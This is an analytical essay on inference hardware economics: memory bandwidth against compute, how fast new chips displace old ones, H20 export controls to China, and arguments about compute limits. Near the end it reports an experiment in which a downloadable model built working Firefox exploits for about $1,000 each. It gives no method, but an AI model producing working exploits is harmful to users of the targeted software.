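Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from memory the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The processor therefore spends much of decode waiting for data. Somala says chips typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity in decode, compared with 30–50% in training.

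Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of them from memory to write each token. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its processor is. A B300 can read 8 terabytes a second and could write up to 114 tokens, or 2.4 times as many.

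According to Somala's figures, chips' arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years, while their memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold. A four-year-old chip would have about 11% of a new chip's arithmetic speed but nearly 40% of its bandwidth.

Bandwidth per chip grows more slowly than arithmetic speed, which slows turnover, but growth in the number of chips limits the effect. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and arithmetic speed per chip grows 1.73-fold, the number of chips grows 1.44-fold. Each chip's bandwidth grows 1.26-fold a year, so total bandwidth grows 1.83-fold. New chips would then supply half of the world's bandwidth after 14 months, compared with nine months for compute.

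Even 14 months may be too long. Nvidia's Rubin has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, 6.6 times that of the 2022 H100. That is growth of about 1.6-fold a year, twice the pace of Somala's trend.

Somala also says that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of a current chip's inference performance, but this estimate was already too high for the H100 once the next generation, the B200, arrived. The H100 has only 42% of the B200's memory bandwidth. It has 70% of the H200's, but the H200 is an upgraded chip of the same generation.

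Operators can make better use of old chips by running prefill and decode on separate chips. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) lists this separation among the main techniques at leading AI companies. An owner with a mix of chips could assign prefill to those with the fastest arithmetic and decode to older ones with good bandwidth.

### Why new chips gain more than their bandwidth

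A chip that serves many users at once can read the weights once to generate the next token for all of them. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, so memory capacity limits how many users can share each read.

In the example above, the weights leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100, which has 80. If each conversation needs one gigabyte, the chip can serve 10 users. A B300 has 268 gigabytes of usable memory, which leaves room for 198 users. After allowing for the time needed to read all that memory, the H100 generates about 420 tokens a second in total and the B300 about 5,900, a 14-fold difference.

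Linking chips narrows the gap between older and newer ones, because linked chips can share one copy of the weights. Eight linked H100s have enough memory for 570 users and generate about 3,000 tokens a second per chip, compared with 7,700 per chip for eight B300s. This 2.6-fold gap is close to the difference in memory bandwidth. Communication between the chips would reduce both throughput figures.

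Old chips therefore keep much of their value as long as the model fits comfortably in one of their servers, but the largest models no longer do. Nvidia reports that a rack of 72 GB300s does up to 15 times as much agentic work per megawatt as a server of eight H200s on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as much on one with 2.8 trillion. GB300s are B300 chips paired with Nvidia processors. If each parameter takes half a byte, the first model needs 800 gigabytes of memory and the second needs 1,400. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes, so the larger model would not fit, which probably explains much of the jump. These are best-case figures, and Nvidia has an interest in reporting large gains.

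*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to capture these effects. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports the main results. On the agentic work that the index models, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. A B300 in an eight-chip server would therefore still have about 13 times the capacity of an H100.

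Tests on real hardware also show large gains. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Nvidia's newer racks with H100s and AMD chips. According to a summary on the industry forum SemiWiki, the racks generated 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's previous generation, depending on how quickly each user needed an answer. A GB300 costs more than an H100, so a 25-fold gain per chip might be 16-fold per dollar at the earlier chip prices, toward the low end of that range.

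The difference may keep growing. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, written for Nvidia, Elmeleegy (2026) says that agentic output per dollar rose up to 30-fold from the GB300's generation to Rubin, while memory capacity per chip rose only 3%.

### Do new chips hold 78% of inference capacity?

In an earlier calculation, chips from the last year made up 78% of agentic inference capacity and 62% of compute. These shares were based on annual growth factors of 4.6 and 2.6, respectively, which Li estimated from the index and Epoch AI's sales data, and on the assumption that both factors describe growth in the stock.

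The compute figure of 2.6 is consistent with growth in either the stock of chips or the flow of new ones. Assuming steady sales growth, Epoch AI's totals imply that the stock grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026 and quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold.

The answer changes little for inference. Suppose the 4.6-fold growth applies to yearly sales of inference capacity, and that those sales had previously grown 2.5-fold a year. The old stock would be 1.67 times the previous year's sales, and the latest year would have added 4.6 times those sales. New chips would then provide 73% of inference capacity (4.6/6.27), compared with 61% in the same calculation for compute.

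If the two growth rates describe the stock, the year added 3.6 units of inference capacity and 1.6 units of compute for every unit of each already there. New chips therefore had 2.25 times as much inference capacity per unit of compute as old ones, which indicates how much better suited they are to agentic work. A GB300 has ten times as much inference capacity per unit of compute as an H100. The average gain is much lower because many of the new chips were not in GB300 racks and the old stock already included some recent chips.

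Software gains could lower new chips' 78% share of capacity. If better software speeds up every chip equally, total capacity rises but each chip's share stays the same. The Decoder reports that Nvidia raised output on one test 2.7-fold in six months on the same hardware. If the 4.6-fold growth included a 1.5-fold gain for chips already installed, new chips would account for only 67% of capacity. An index built from hardware specifications should exclude most of this effect, but it would also miss improvements that favor old chips.

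Owners can also upgrade old servers with parts that chip controls don't cover. Agents repeatedly reuse the same long context, and SemiAnalysis explains that this pushes operators to move KV caches into cheaper memory or storage. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this on eight B300s that served 512 coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that shared storage raised output 3.7-fold because the chips didn't have to reprocess old context. Older chips have less memory, so they might benefit even more, but the test didn't include any.

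The index's result depends most on the workload it models, which is agents with long contexts. That workload favors large memories and fast links, which a model that fits on one chip and serves one person doesn't need.

### The H20: weak for training, strong for inference

If a rule limits only one property of a chip, a chip that complies can still outperform a banned one at some inference tasks. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with the 2023 rule, but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the H100, and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Somala says that when few users share a chip, the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100, which the US had already barred from China.

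China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but they have the memory bandwidth of 1.8 million H100s. If all other chips had the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, measuring by bandwidth instead of arithmetic would raise China's recorded share at the end of 2025 from just over 5% to about 12%. The rule covered far less of the flow of bandwidth than of arithmetic.

The H20s look much less impressive for large-scale agentic work. If an H20 can do 1.2 times as much as an H100, and a GB300 can do 25 times as much as an H100, all 1.5 million H20s equal about 72,000 GB300s, or 1,000 racks. Comparing only arithmetic throughput gives a similar figure of 90,000. The 72,000 figure is probably too high, because the H20 loses its advantage over the H100 when many users share a chip and arithmetic becomes the limit.

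IFP argued for restricting the H20 in early 2025, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million of the chips for more than $16 billion. It pointed out that inference chips now help develop models by producing training data and running reinforcement learning. It also argued, as it later did about the H200, that the sales would use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers needed.

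IFP thought the order probably broke an existing rule against using US chips in Chinese supercomputers. To stay below the rule's threshold, the buyers would have had to spread the chips across about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 H20s each. The US government soon told Nvidia that it needed a license to export them. For the longer term, IFP proposed a limit on memory bandwidth, or a ban on exporting any data center chip packaged with HBM if exporters can't sell that HBM separately.

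Somala argues for acting early because of the stock of chips buyers would already hold. Export controls usually take one or two years to have their full effect, but Somala expects a longer delay for inference because buyers can keep using old chips. Each H20 sold before a ban would therefore keep its value for longer than a training chip.

The main objection is that a ban sends customers to Huawei for inference, where its chips are most competitive. DeepSeek got about 60% of an H100's inference performance from Huawei's Ascend 910C, even though it later failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips. Chinese companies can therefore replace Nvidia more easily for inference than for training. Nvidia's argument about keeping Chinese developers on its software is also stronger for inference, which gives those developers an easy first use for Huawei's chips.

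IFP answered that Huawei could make only a limited number of chips, because it had parts for only about a million 910Cs and couldn't yet replace those parts with Chinese ones at scale. Later events mostly support this, although Huawei's use of slower memory for prefill eased the shortage somewhat.

American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods too, so the efficiency of Chinese software does not show that chip limits are pointless. It also does not show that controls should be stricter, as Somala argues after calculating that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would more than make up for having 15 times less hardware. One of DeepSeek's methods shrinks the KV cache by over 90%, which makes arithmetic matter more for short and medium prompts and removes some of the H20's advantage.

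On balance, the case for restricting the H20 was good in 2025. The chip gave China far more inference capacity than the rule's measure captured, when no Chinese maker could supply an equivalent in such numbers. The case has weakened as larger models and new racks have reduced what H20s can contribute.

### Do controls limit use more than training?

Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. A country with little compute can still put enough of it into one leading model, but that leaves less for experiments, other developers and users.

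DeepSeek's V3 run supports the part of the argument about training. The 2,048 H800s it used were less than half a percent of the compute that Chinese companies legally held at the end of 2024, so a much stricter control on total supply would still have left enough for that run.

The United States also leads China in total capacity, though by less than Heim's text states. Heim puts US compute at roughly ten times China's, but the accompanying chart shows the United States with 77% of the world total and China with 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Epoch AI's later estimates of 72% and 10% give a ratio of about seven.

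It is harder to show that the compute gap limits what China can do with AI. Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on compute. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Dividing them by share of compute would put 1.4 billion in the United States and 200 million in China. The ratio supports Heim's argument, but 200 million agents could still do a great deal of work.

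Compute is also an imperfect way to weigh China's older Nvidia chips against Huawei's newer systems. Under the Inference Performance Index, the Nvidia chips would count for less and the Huawei systems might count for more. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips into one fast group, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and says this may be where Huawei competes best.

If Heim is right, Chinese companies should run short of chips when many people start using their models. Chinese orders for H20s jumped after DeepSeek released its models, which is some evidence of this, but the orders may partly reflect fear of a ban.

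Heim also expects a shortage of compute to limit China's influence abroad, which is less convincing. A Chinese developer can publish a model's weights, and foreign users can then run it on their own chips. Controls reduce the services that Chinese companies can sell, but they don't prevent a good Chinese model from spreading on American hardware.

Training and use are also becoming harder to separate. As reinforcement learning and test-time compute grow, developing a leading model takes more of the capacity that would otherwise serve users. Controls may therefore limit the best Chinese models more than they did in 2025. Heim expected a similar effect because training clusters keep growing, and China would need about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s.

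### How the answer depends on the use

How fast new chips take over depends on what makes a chip useful for a particular job.

| Use | What to count | New chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | New chips reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale agentic service | Agentic inference capacity | 78% | 95% | 99% | 5–6 months |
| General measure | Compute in H100e | 60% | 84% | 94% | 9 months |
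| Long reasoning on a few problems | Memory bandwidth | 45% | 70% | 84% | 14 months |
| Small models that run well on any chip | Number of Nvidia chips | 37% | 58% | 70% | 18 months |

The first row assumes that capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which one year of data can't establish. The last row starts from about 10 million Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, adds the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026, and assumes that sales keep rising 1.3-fold a year. This is a pessimistic case because it counts a new chip as no better than an old one, but new chips still become the majority in a year and a half.

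Production controls work even better for large-scale service than the original argument suggests. A company with millions of users needs large memories, fast links and low power use, and older chips are worse on all three. Someone who kept 100,000 H100s outside the controls could handle about as much agentic work as 4,000 GB300s, or 56 racks. That could support a useful private service, but it could not compete with a large cloud company.

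Old chips compete better with new ones when the work is long reasoning on a few problems. A model generates a chain of reasoning one token after another, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. With the 70-gigabyte model above, a million tokens would take at least 5.8 hours on one H100 and 2.4 hours on one B300. According to the SemiWiki summary, the new racks also lose some of their advantage when very few requests run at once, because that work fits within eight chips. An owner can also run separate attempts at one problem on scattered old chips and keep the best result.

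A control on new chips would therefore limit how many hard problems an outsider could work on at once, but it might not stop the outsider from solving a particular one. But work that needs thousands of agents over many months, such as automated AI research, resembles large-scale service, where new chips would have a large advantage.

Small deployments are the hardest to control through chip production. Old or modest chips can be the better buy. Nexithon Technologies cites Amazon figures in which an H100 delivers 3.5 times the output of a small L4 chip at three times the cost, while the mid-range L40S delivers 2.5 times the L4's output at 1.7 times the cost. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a study by university researchers, likewise found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest and that the best choice depends on the model and the budget.

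Some of these small uses are dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At $4 an hour for an H200, $1,000 would pay for 250 chip-hours, or about 31 hours on an eight-chip server. Even the draft treaty to halt superintelligence would allow someone to own such a server, because it lets people keep up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites.
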